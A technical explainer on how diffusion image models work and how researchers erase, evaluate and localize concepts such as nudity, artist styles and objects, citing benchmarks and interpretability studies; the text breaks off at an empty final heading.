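# Interpretability and concept erasure in diffusion image-generation models

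## How a diffusion model makes an image from a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, released with open weights in 2022; FLUX, PixArt and SANA came later. These models train on very large collections of captioned images, mostly scraped from the web, and learn whatever those images show. Concept erasure is the attempt to edit a model so that it stops generating a chosen concept but can still generate everything else. In this literature, a concept is anything nameable that an image can show, such as an object, an artist's style, a character or nudity.

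Every erasure method acts at some step between the prompt and the image, and its strengths and failures depend largely on which step.

### Learning to remove noise

Training starts from finished pictures and spoils them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a clean image x₀ and mixed it with random Gaussian noise ε, in proportions that depend on a timestep t:

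xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" used 1,000 timesteps, and at the last one the original image has a weight of about 0.006. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep t directly, so training doesn't require adding the noise step by step.

A network called the denoiser then receives the noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise that was added. Its loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over random images, timesteps and noise samples. Ho and colleagues obtained this loss by dropping the weighting terms from a more principled one, a bound on the likelihood of the training data. The simpler loss produced much better images, lowering the FID on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, from 13.51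 to 3.17. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better. Ho and colleagues attributed the improvement to the simpler loss giving more relative weight to the noisier timesteps, where the prediction is harder.

Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, and at each step the sampler subtracts a scaled share of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise z:

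xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ + σₜ · z

Here αₜ is the factor for a single step, ᾱₜ is the running product of these factors, and σₜ sets the amount of fresh noise. The slightly cleaner result goes back into the same denoiser. Citing earlier work, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) note in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* that coarse structure settles early and detail comes late. An edit that acts only in the last few steps may therefore come after the model has laid out the object the edit was meant to prevent.

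### The compressed space

Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training time of the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and the time to generate 50,000 sample images at about five days on one high-end GPU. To reduce this computation, they first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. Diffusion then runs entirely on latents, with the same noise-prediction loss, and the decoder runs once at the end.

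According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and outputs four channels. A 512×512 colour image becomes a 64×64×4 latent, which holds 48 times fewer numbers. Nearly all large image and video generators now work this way, according to the textbook chapter in *Generative Models* (2026). The autoencoder plays little part in erasure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts existing methods by the component they change: the text encoder, the denoiser, the guidance step, or language models that rewrite prompts.

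### How the prompt reaches the image

The prompt first passes through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a frozen copy of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder outputs one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these vectors enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers.

A cross-attention layer works on every position of the image separately. From the activation at that position it computes a query. From each text vector it computes a key and a value. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and hands the position the weighted sum of the values:

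Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the image, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the dimension of a query vector. At a position where a horse's leg is forming, the token "horse" might get most of the weight, so the position receives mostly that token's value vector. The matrices that produce the keys and values act only on text, which makes them a natural target for changing how a word affects the image.

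Self-attention layers use the same formula, except that the keys and values come from other positions in the image. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, one made from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention contributed in both pictures. This is only one pair of pictures, but it illustrates why a model can still draw an object after the link from the word to the image is cut.

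### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a denoiser follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual fix comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network to work both with and without its condition, by blanking the condition at random during training; CompVis did the same with 10% of the captions for versions 1.3 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. At generation time the denoiser runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

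guided = uncond + w(cond − uncond)

Suppose the noise were a single number, with an unprompted prediction of 0.2, a prompted prediction of 0.5, and a guidance scale w of 7.5, the value in CompVis's example code. The guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, far outside the range of the two original predictions. Setting w to 1 gives the prompted prediction, and setting it to 0 ignores the prompt. Higher values make images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Subtracting the difference between the two predictions, instead of adding it, pushes the image away from the prompt, and several erasure methods build on this.

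Papers differ in notation. Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w)cond − w·uncond, so their w is one lower than the w here. A w of 7.5 here is 6.5 in their version, and both give 2.45. Copying a setting from a paper therefore requires checking which form the paper uses.

Guidance also changes how much an edit inside the network affects the result. If an edit shifts the noise prediction by a small amount δ in the prompted run alone, the guided result moves by 7.5δ. The same shift in both runs moves the result by only δ, because most of it cancels in the subtraction. Adding the shift to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted one moves the result by 14δ. These figures are only a guide, because a real network is not linear. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports the same cancellation from editing activations in SDXL, a larger successor to the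 first Stable Diffusion models. Changes made to both runs inhibited each other, so the researchers chose to apply them with opposite signs.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL is a U-Net. It consists mainly of convolutions, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the input. One path shrinks the grid of positions in stages, a bottleneck processes the grid at its smallest, and a second path enlarges it again. Shortcuts connect stages of equal size on the two paths. Some of these stages also contain attention blocks. The U-Net of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, has 11 blocks with cross-attention, which researchers name by position. For example, down.2.1 is on the shrinking path, mid.0 is in the bottleneck, and up.0.1 is on the enlarging path.

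Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 256×256 image has a 32×32 latent, which gives 256 tokens when the patches are two units wide. The tokens pass through one stack of blocks, and the grid stays the same size throughout. Apart from a position code, nothing in the network marks which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn spatial structure from data. It still beat the earlier U-Net models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and image quality kept improving as the network grew.

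That first diffusion transformer took class labels such as "malamute" instead of sentences. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes the different ways its successors added text input. PixArt-α added cross-attention layers much like those of the U-Net. The MM-DiT design, which Stable Diffusion 3 introduced and FLUX builds on, uses joint attention, in which text tokens and image tokens have separate weights but attend to one another in a single operation. An erasure method that rewrites the text's key and value matrices therefore has an obvious target in PixArt's cross-attention layers. In FLUX, the image influences the text vectors as they change from layer to layer, so the same edit has no exact counterpart.

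According to *oboro* (2025), mainstream models moved from U-Nets to transformers after about 2023. Erasure research has moved more slowly. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) still reports results on SDXL Turbo, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which all use U-Nets.

Models also differ in how many steps they take. The original number was 1,000, but Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x typically use about 50. SDXL Turbo needs only one to four because it was distilled from SDXL, which means it was trained to reach in a few large steps what SDXL reaches in many. It also runs without guidance by default. Many newer transformer models use rectified flow, a training scheme that learns nearly straight paths from noise to image and therefore needs fewer steps, as *DiTailed* (2026) explains. A guided 50-step image takes 100 runs of the denoiser, two per step, while a one-step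 Turbo image takes one. Turbo therefore takes less compute to study, but an edit that works in one step has not been tested in a process where 49 later steps can undo its effect.

### What differs from a language model

Most tools for interpreting these networks come from research on language models and need some adapting. A language model processes a sequence of tokens, and each layer computes one vector per token. A diffusion model runs the same denoiser at every noise level, changing only the input and the timestep, so each layer computes one vector, called an activation, for each image position at each denoising step. A position's activations at neighbouring steps are very similar. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues sampled one layer every ten steps and found that a linear prediction from the previous sample explained 67% of the variance in the later ones. Treating each step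 as independent evidence would therefore count much of the same information several times.

The activations also form a spatial grid, so a researcher can lay the activity over the picture as a heat map and see whether it covers the horse or the field. In a language model, the equivalent is checking at which word something becomes active. With guidance on, each step produces two sets of activations, one in a prompted branch and one in an unprompted branch. A layer with a 16×16 grid, in a guided model that takes 50 steps, therefore produces 25,600 activation vectors for one image. Anyone reporting an edit has to say which positions, steps and branches it affected.

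Work on erasure often uses one of these borrowed tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Each feature is a fixed vector, called its decoder direction, multiplied by an activation strength. Researchers train the SAE to reproduce the original activation as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. They hope that individual features will match nameable concepts, so that turning one down during generation, a form of steering, removes that concept and little else.

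### Why people want concepts removed

The demand for concept erasure dates from the first open release of Stable Diffusion. Version 1 was trained on LAION-5B, a set of about five billion captioned images scraped from the web. CompVis warned that the data contain adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safeguards. Gandikota and colleagues ran version 1.4 on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and a nudity detector flagged 796 of the results.

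Artists also object that a model prompted for art "in the style of" a named person can imitate people who still make a living from that style, including Kelly McKernan, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng. Several artists have sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who offers a model to the public faces similar problems with copyrighted characters and the faces of real people.

Filtering prompts or finished images takes little compute, but users can rephrase their prompts to get past a filter, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete it. Retraining on filtered data addresses the cause but requires building the model again, and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained this way, still produced 417 flagged images on the same I2P prompts. Erasure edits the existing model, using a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

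How robust an erasure must be depends on whether an attacker has the model's weights. Xiahou and colleagues distinguish an online service, where an attacker can only enter prompts and see the images, from a public release, where the attacker has the whole model. An erasure done by an add-on module, such as one that changes activations during generation, can work for an online service. In a public release, a user can run the model without the module, so the erasure has to change the weights.

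Researchers also call this work "unlearning", which causes some confusion. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reserves that term for undoing the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. A concept such as nudity, by contrast, may have been learned from millions of images that nobody has identified. Xiahou and colleagues, like many others, also use "unlearning" for removing concepts.

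Gandikota and colleagues presented their edit to the weights as permanent and impossible to bypass, even for users who have the weights. But by 2025, Kim and Qi had catalogued a range of attacks on models with erased concepts, some of which need only a carefully chosen prompt.

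## Deciding what counts as erased and measuring it

Much of the disagreement over whether erasure works comes from the word "erased". Suppose someone says they have erased horses from a model. They could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

- The model draws no horse when the prompt contains the word "horse".
- It draws no horse when the prompt describes one without naming it.
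- It draws no horse for any input, including strange strings of text that an attacker found by automated search, or vectors that bypass the text encoder.
- It still draws no horse after someone trains it further.

Kim and Qi describe erasure as preventing a concept "across all inputs", but their formula covers only prompts that include the concept. Testers can run many prompts that name the concept or refer to it indirectly, but this can't prove a claim about every input, because failing to find the concept may only mean that nobody searched well enough. It therefore helps to distinguish suppression, where the concept no longer appears under the prompts tested, from removal, where the model has lost the ability to generate it from any input.

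### Who needs which claim

For an online service, it is usually enough that the model no longer produces the concept when a prompt names or describes it, with filters to catch other cases. If the weights are released publicly, the two stronger claims must hold.

Rights holders mostly care about outputs. In US copyright law, the question is whether an image is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no formula settles this. Testing only the name "Mickey Mouse" is not enough, because a description might still produce the character. Deleting the training images doesn't guarantee that the model can't draw him either. CommonCanvas, a model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because its data included people's own photographs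 from places like Disney World. People who demand deletion of their personal data have a different complaint, which suppressing outputs may not resolve.

The content regulators ban may differ from the concept researchers erase. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban protects identifiable people and does not cover consensual material or fictional characters (Soares, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026). Erasing "nudity" would therefore remove a great deal of legal content, and no classifier can determine from an image whether the person in it consented. Providers need "adequate technical safeguards",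 which can include safe prompt design or abuse detection (TechCentral.ie, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Erasure is one possible safeguard among several. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

### UnlearnCanvas and its three scores

For objects and styles, many papers report results on the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024). Zhang, Fan and colleagues took 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to redraw each one in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the resulting images until it could draw the combinations reliably, and trained classifiers to identify the object and the style in a picture. The tests use 50 of the styles. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used the benchmark's fine-tuned model and prompts to test erasure with sparse autoencoders.

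The artificial styles make scoring much more reliable. The classifier identified 98% of the styles in generated images, whereas a similar classifier trained on real paintings identified only 56.7% in images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0. However, the model learned the artificial styles in a short, controlled round of extra training, so erasing them may be easier or harder than erasing the style of a painter whose work appeared throughout its web training data.

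Each erased concept gets three scores:

- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of images, made from prompts for the erased concept, that the classifier does not recognise as that concept.
- **In-domain retention** is the share of images of other concepts of the same kind that it still recognises, such as dogs after an erasure of horses.
- **Cross-domain retention** is the same share for the other kind of concept, such as the Van Gogh style after an erasure of horses.

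Here are three methods from the object results, in percent, with a plain average added:

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 56.11 |
| SEOT | 23.25 | 95.57 | 82.71 | 67.18 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |

UCE, which edits cross-attention weights directly, has higher unlearning accuracy than SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights. But after UCE erased one object, the model failed on about six in ten images of the other objects and on nearly two-thirds of the images testing styles. SalUn more often failed to suppress the target, but it damaged very little else.

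The average can also be misleading. SEOT left the erased object in more than three-quarters of the images and still had a higher average than UCE. An unedited model would score roughly 0, 100 and 100, for an average of about 67. Because an average near that is compatible with no erasure at all, the three scores should always appear separately.

Unlearning accuracy can also be high when the images are ruined, because it only requires that the classifier not detect the erased object. If that object is a horse, a grey smear counts as a success just as a good picture of an empty field does. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with ESD, the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues. After ESD erased an object, prompts for it often produced pictures with no clear object, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". ESD's score dropped when the object to erase was the sea, because the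 formless pictures still looked like waves. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, a later paper by Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), measures the damage directly by reporting a separate rate of visual artifacts.

Narrower targets are harder to erase without losing related content. When the target was a combination, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style, ESD suppressed it in 91.42% of images but kept only 4.88% of other objects in that style and 14.72% of the same object in other styles. Erasing several targets in sequence can also cause more damage than erasing one. UCE's average retention fell from 81.42% to 29.38% when the researchers erased a second style.

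### Other measures and how they mislead

**CLIP similarity.** CLIP can score how well an image matches a caption. Scores should be low for the erased concept and high for everything else. *ScaleErasure* (2026) uses CLIP scores to measure the erasure of Pikachu and SpongeBob. A low score for the erased concept has the same weakness as unlearning accuracy, because a ruined image also matches its caption badly. The scores for everything else usually come from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that these scores reflect general usability, not whether related concepts survive, such as cameras after guns are erased.

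FID rates a whole set of images at once, so it can miss the loss of a single concept. It can also improve after an erasure that damages other concepts. In *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), erasing objects with ESD lowered FID from 42.85 to 34.81, nominally better than the original model, but the share of similar objects the model could still draw fell from 94.5% to 74.6%. FID also depends on the prompts and the reference images, which makes values from different papers hard to compare.

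For nudity, researchers usually generate one image for each I2P prompt and count the exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector finds. *TEA* (2026) reports eight remaining detections, over 99% fewer than Stable Diffusion 1.4. This relative reduction matters more than the share of clean images, because most I2P prompts don't produce nudity even without erasure. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three people label every image from the unedited model. Only 15.52% of the I2P images showed nudity, so about 84% were clean before any erasure.

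The detectors make many mistakes. Across four sets of prompts, NudeNet agreed with the human labels for nudity on 81.8% of images, which is less than the 84% it would have scored by calling every image clean. Recall, the share of truly unsafe images that a detector catches, is a more useful measure than accuracy. A classifier called MHSC was right about horror in 73.61% of images but caught only 16.04% of the horrific ones. Chen and colleagues chose a vision-language model that answers a yes-or-no question about each image, which caught 94.75%.

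Whether a concept counts as erased also depends on how high a classifier must rank it for it to count as present. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), an artist's style counts as present if it is among the classifier's top ten predictions, but an object such as a church or a parachute must be the top prediction. An object ranked second therefore counts as erased, even though a style with the same rank would count as present.

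**Human judgement.** People notice ruined images and odd leftovers that a classifier misses, but they are slow and disagree with each other, especially about abstract or artistic pictures. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of human raters, and left out hateful and extremist content because judging it depends too much on context. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) acknowledges that no measure of complete erasure is perfect, and combines human ratings with a model judge and an image-similarity score.

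### What newer benchmarks found

EMMA covers 206 concepts in five groups, with 13 measures. Wei and colleagues reviewed nine papers that proposed erasure methods and found that six tested only prompts that name the concept. Their own tests add synonyms and descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as describing a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. They also ran every prompt on the unedited model. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the concept, before and after erasure with MACE, a method that edits cross-attention weights.

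| Concepts | Named: original | Named: MACE | Long description: original | Long description: MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 5.7 | 98.6 | 23.2 | 70.5 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 |
| Art styles | 32.2 | 96.4 | 89.1 | 93.1 |
| Unsafe content | 47.1 | 81.4 | 60.6 | 65.5 |
| Company logos | 57.3 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 89.5 |

Erased objects came back in about three in ten images when the prompt described them. The much better score for celebrities, 97.6, is weak evidence of erasure, because the original Stable Diffusion could hardly ever draw the right person from a description. For unsafe content, MACE scored 65.5 on long descriptions, less than five points better than the original model. Without the original model's score, a reader would probably take 65.5 for a moderate success.

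Erasure harmed similar concepts more than random ones. After MACE erased an object, the model still generated 91.6% of randomly chosen objects but only 79.4% of similar ones, such as a motorbike after erasing bicycles. The unedited model generated both groups equally well.

Wei and colleagues also measured social bias by checking whether pictures of "a person" look more like the model's pictures of men or of women. ESD raised the score for bias towards men in all five groups, from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014. They write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but their CLIP-based scores for ethnicity did not increase.

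UCE did far better here than on UnlearnCanvas, suppressing 82.6% of named objects and keeping 93.4% of random ones. The two benchmarks use different models, and Zhang and colleagues had set UCE to replace each object with the next one alphabetically. These differences may explain part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues found the same for explicit content in a NeurIPS 2025 paper that tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the settings recommended in the original papers. One version of ESD cut unsafe images on I2P by only 6.40% when it targeted nudity, violence and horror together through a list of 14 keywords, but it cut nude images by 72.11% when its only target was the keyword "nudity".

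The strongest suppression also came with worse image quality. SLD, which changes the guidance step but not the model's weights, cut unsafe images by 58.43% at its medium setting and 91.81% at its maximum, while FID on harmless captions worsened from 24.02 to 33.43. MACE cut unsafe images by 84.99% on prompts designed to defeat erasure, but it had the worst image quality of all 13 methods, so some of that resistance may come from general damage to the model.

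Other benchmarks test more kinds of input. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), M-ErasureBench uses learned embeddings and inverted latents as well as text prompts, and many methods that pass with text prompts fail with the other two.

### What to fix before starting

1. **The claim.** Write down which inputs it covers, and whether an attacker will have the weights.
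2. **The boundary of the target.** Decide the awkward cases in advance, such as whether a child in a Spider-Man costume counts as Spider-Man.
3. **What has to survive.** List neighbour concepts as well as unrelated ones, and set the lowest acceptable score for each.
4. **The detector.** Fix its threshold, and measure its recall on a hand-labelled sample of images from the model in question.
5. **The baseline.** Run the unedited model on every test prompt with the same random seeds, number of steps and guidance scale.
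6. **Ruined images.** Count them separately, and do not let them pass as successful erasures.
7. **The full set of targets.** If more requests will follow, test the model after all of them, not only after the first.

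## Tracing a concept to model components and training images

Researchers use the term attribution both for finding which layers of a model generate a concept, such as a horse, and for finding which training images the model learned it from. Knowing the layers can suggest where to edit the model to erase the concept, while knowing the images can support a copyright claim or show what to leave out of the data before retraining.

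### Heat maps of a word's influence

Cross-attention weights are the clue that takes the least compute to obtain. Overlaying the weights for "horse" on the finished picture produces a heat map. DAAM, a method that Raphael Tang and colleagues published in 2022, combines these maps across layers and denoising steps into one map per word.

ConceptAttention, a 2025 method by Alec Helbling and colleagues, makes heat maps from the outputs of the attention layers in models with joint attention, such as FLUX. According to *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025), this work showed that attention in models like FLUX can produce high-quality maps of where a concept appears.

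A DAAM heat map shows which parts of an image a word influenced, but not whether the image would change without the word. DAAM also works only for words in the prompt. If a horse appears because the prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack, there is no "horse" token to map.

### Causal tracing

Finding out what a layer contributes requires changing something inside the model and looking at the result. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did this for Stable Diffusion with causal tracing, a method from research on language models. It works as follows:

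1. Generate an image from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and save the activations of every layer.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent "Van Gogh", and generate again. The new image no longer has the style.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at every denoising step replace the activations of one layer with the saved ones.
4. Use CLIP to score how well the image matches the original prompt. If the style has come back, the layer counts as causal.

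The researchers set the minimum score by having people judge images from ten prompts for each kind of concept. They then traced objects, styles, colours and actions, using 560 captions for styles alone.

The causal layers were scattered across the U-Net, with more on the enlarging path than elsewhere, and they differed by kind of concept. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the bottleneck brought back only actions. Most other cross-attention layers made little difference, which surprised the researchers because the prompt enters the U-Net through these layers. Much of the effect came from self-attention and convolutional blocks.

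The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For every kind of concept, the only place that restored it was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the concept's name (for instance, the end of "Van Gogh").

Both results differ from what Kevin Meng and colleagues found in language models. When they traced facts in GPT-style models, the causal layers were close together in the middle of the network, and they were feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The difference may come partly from the experiments. A language model produces its answer in one pass, and the tracing restores the activation at a single token. Basu and colleagues restored a whole U-Net layer at every image position and every denoising step. That passes on a lot of information about the original picture, so it is less surprising that many layers could bring the concept back.

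They also added noise to the entire text embedding, so that the U-Net received no usable prompt. Restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original image. This result, like the pair of car pictures that Gandikota and colleagues compared, suggests that cutting the link from the word to the image may not be enough to erase a concept.

### A few cross-attention layers

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that causal tracing worked poorly on later models. The single causal location in the text encoder appeared again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5, a different kind of text encoder. No layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

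The researchers therefore tried the reverse experiment, called LocoGen. They gave most cross-attention layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gave a few adjacent layers a version without the concept, such as "a house in the style of a painting". If the Van Gogh style disappeared, those few layers controlled it. They moved this window of layers through the U-Net to find the smallest window that removed the style.

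In most models, two to five adjacent layers were enough. The table shows where this window of layers starts, in the paper's numbering. "Facts" are things like who the president of the United States is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

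Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the change, and confirmed in 92.58% of cases that the style, object or fact had changed. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. This suggests that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the fine-tuning data, so a map of a base model may also be useful for its fine-tuned versions. Such maps are limited, however, because locations can differ even between facts of the same kind. In DeepFloyd, the British monarch depended on layers starting at layer 6, and the American president on layers starting at layer 12.

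Researchers can also search within layers. For each of the 1,280 neurons in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues measured how differently it responded to prompts with and without a style. Switching off the 50 or 100 neurons with the largest differences removed the style, but image quality fell as they switched off more neurons. Some of these neurons probably serve other concepts too. Later work often searches for sparse autoencoder features instead. For example, *SharedSAE* (2026) ranks the features in each block by how much more active they are when the prompt contains the concept.

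The 2023 and 2024 experiments measured different things, which may explain why cross-attention mattered little in the first but controlled whether a concept appeared in the second. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back after it has been removed from the prompt. LocoGen tests whether a concept disappears when a few layers no longer receive it. Both results could hold if a concept depends on several layers together, so that none of them can restore it alone. LocoGen's test is more relevant to erasure because it resembles the edit itself.

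### Diffusion transformers

Zarei and colleagues extended the search to PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They first measured how much each text token adds to the image in each block. An attention weight alone doesn't show this, because a token can have a large weight and a tiny value vector. Their measure therefore multiplies the two and takes the length of the result:

contribution of token j at position i = ‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ · vⱼʰ · Wₒʰ ‖

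Here h indexes the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation in one layer. The number a is the attention weight, v is the token's value vector, and Wₒ is the matrix that converts a head's output back into the layer's usual format. Averaging over positions, prompts and random seeds gives each block a score for a concept such as "Batman".

To check the scores, the researchers gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt ("a character walking through a desert") and the other blocks the original prompt ("the Batman walking through a desert"). In PixArt-α they could swap the text input directly. FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block, so they ran the model on both prompts and copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the highest-scoring blocks.

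Zarei and colleagues found that SANA handles most concepts in a few of its ten blocks, while PixArt-α spreads concepts more widely across its 28. In FLUX, giving the top blocks a neutral prompt removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more readily than animals. Changing four blocks of PixArt-α was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve.

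The scores identify the important blocks well, but not perfectly. The researchers also tried every window of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six blocks with the highest scores lowered it to 0.778. The search found a slightly better set even though it considered only adjacent blocks, but it took 28 times as long.

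### Does the location show where to edit?

Knowing where a concept is located in a model sometimes helps to erase it. In 2023, Basu and colleagues changed the weights of one text-encoder layer at a time to erase styles and objects. The edit worked at the first layer, which causal tracing had identified, and had almost no effect at the other eleven. The 2024 paper reports that editing only the cross-attention layers found by LocoGen worked better than editing all of them. Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned either all of PixArt-α or only five of its blocks to erase the styles of 30 artists. The two versions suppressed the styles about equally well, but the five-block version did less damage to other concepts, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

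Finding the layers that control a concept does not always make the concept easy to edit. LocoGen found such layers in DeepFloyd, but editing their weights did not work well. The edit changes how the model responds to the last token of the concept's name. In CLIP, each token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones, so the last vector summarises the whole name. DeepFloyd uses T5, which lets every token draw on every other. This spreads the information across the prompt, so an edit aimed at one token misses the rest.

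Causal tracing would also have been a poor guide to which U-Net layers to edit for erasure. It showed little effect for most cross-attention layers, yet several successful erasure methods edit those layers. Cywiński and Deja adopted the Basu papers' general idea that different blocks handle styles and objects, but chose their two blocks by experiment.

The layer that generates a concept may represent related concepts with nearly the same activations. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in a cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted how many of a target concept's activations lay close to one from a neighbouring concept. The share was 89% for dogs and 81% for horses, but only 27% for castles. After STEREO, a particularly aggressive erasure method, erased castles, the model still produced neighbouring concepts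 such as palaces in about 32% of tests. After it erased dogs, the model produced their neighbours in under 2% of tests. An edit confined to the layer that generates dogs can therefore still damage the model's ability to generate puppies and labradors.

Most of the successes above were also measured with prompts that name the concept, so they show that editing a well-chosen location makes suppression more efficient and less damaging, but not that it removes the concept.

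### Estimating the influence of a training image

To attribute a generated picture to training data, researchers ask whether the model would still produce it if a certain image had been missing from that data. They could test this directly by removing the image and retraining the model, but doing so for each of millions of images would require millions of training runs, so they estimate the answer instead.

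The classic estimate is the influence function:

influence of image i = gᵀ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training image i, which shows how changing the weights would make the model fit that image better or worse. The vector g is the same gradient for the generated picture. H is the Hessian, the matrix describing how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H estimates how the finished weights would shift if image i had counted for less in training. Multiplying the result by g estimates how much that shift would affect the generated picture.

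For a large model, this formula is impossible to compute exactly. With a billion weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries, and each gradient would be as large as the model. A method called TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, then applies the same formula to the short vectors, which it can store and reuse for later pictures.

D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, replaces the usual denoising loss with the squared size of the predicted noise. This works much better, even though the size of the predicted noise has no obvious connection to how well the model fits an image. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Concept-TRAK*. The usual loss depends on randomly drawn noise, so its gradients vary a lot from one draw to the next, and D-TRAK's loss removes some of that randomness.

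### Unlearning the generated picture

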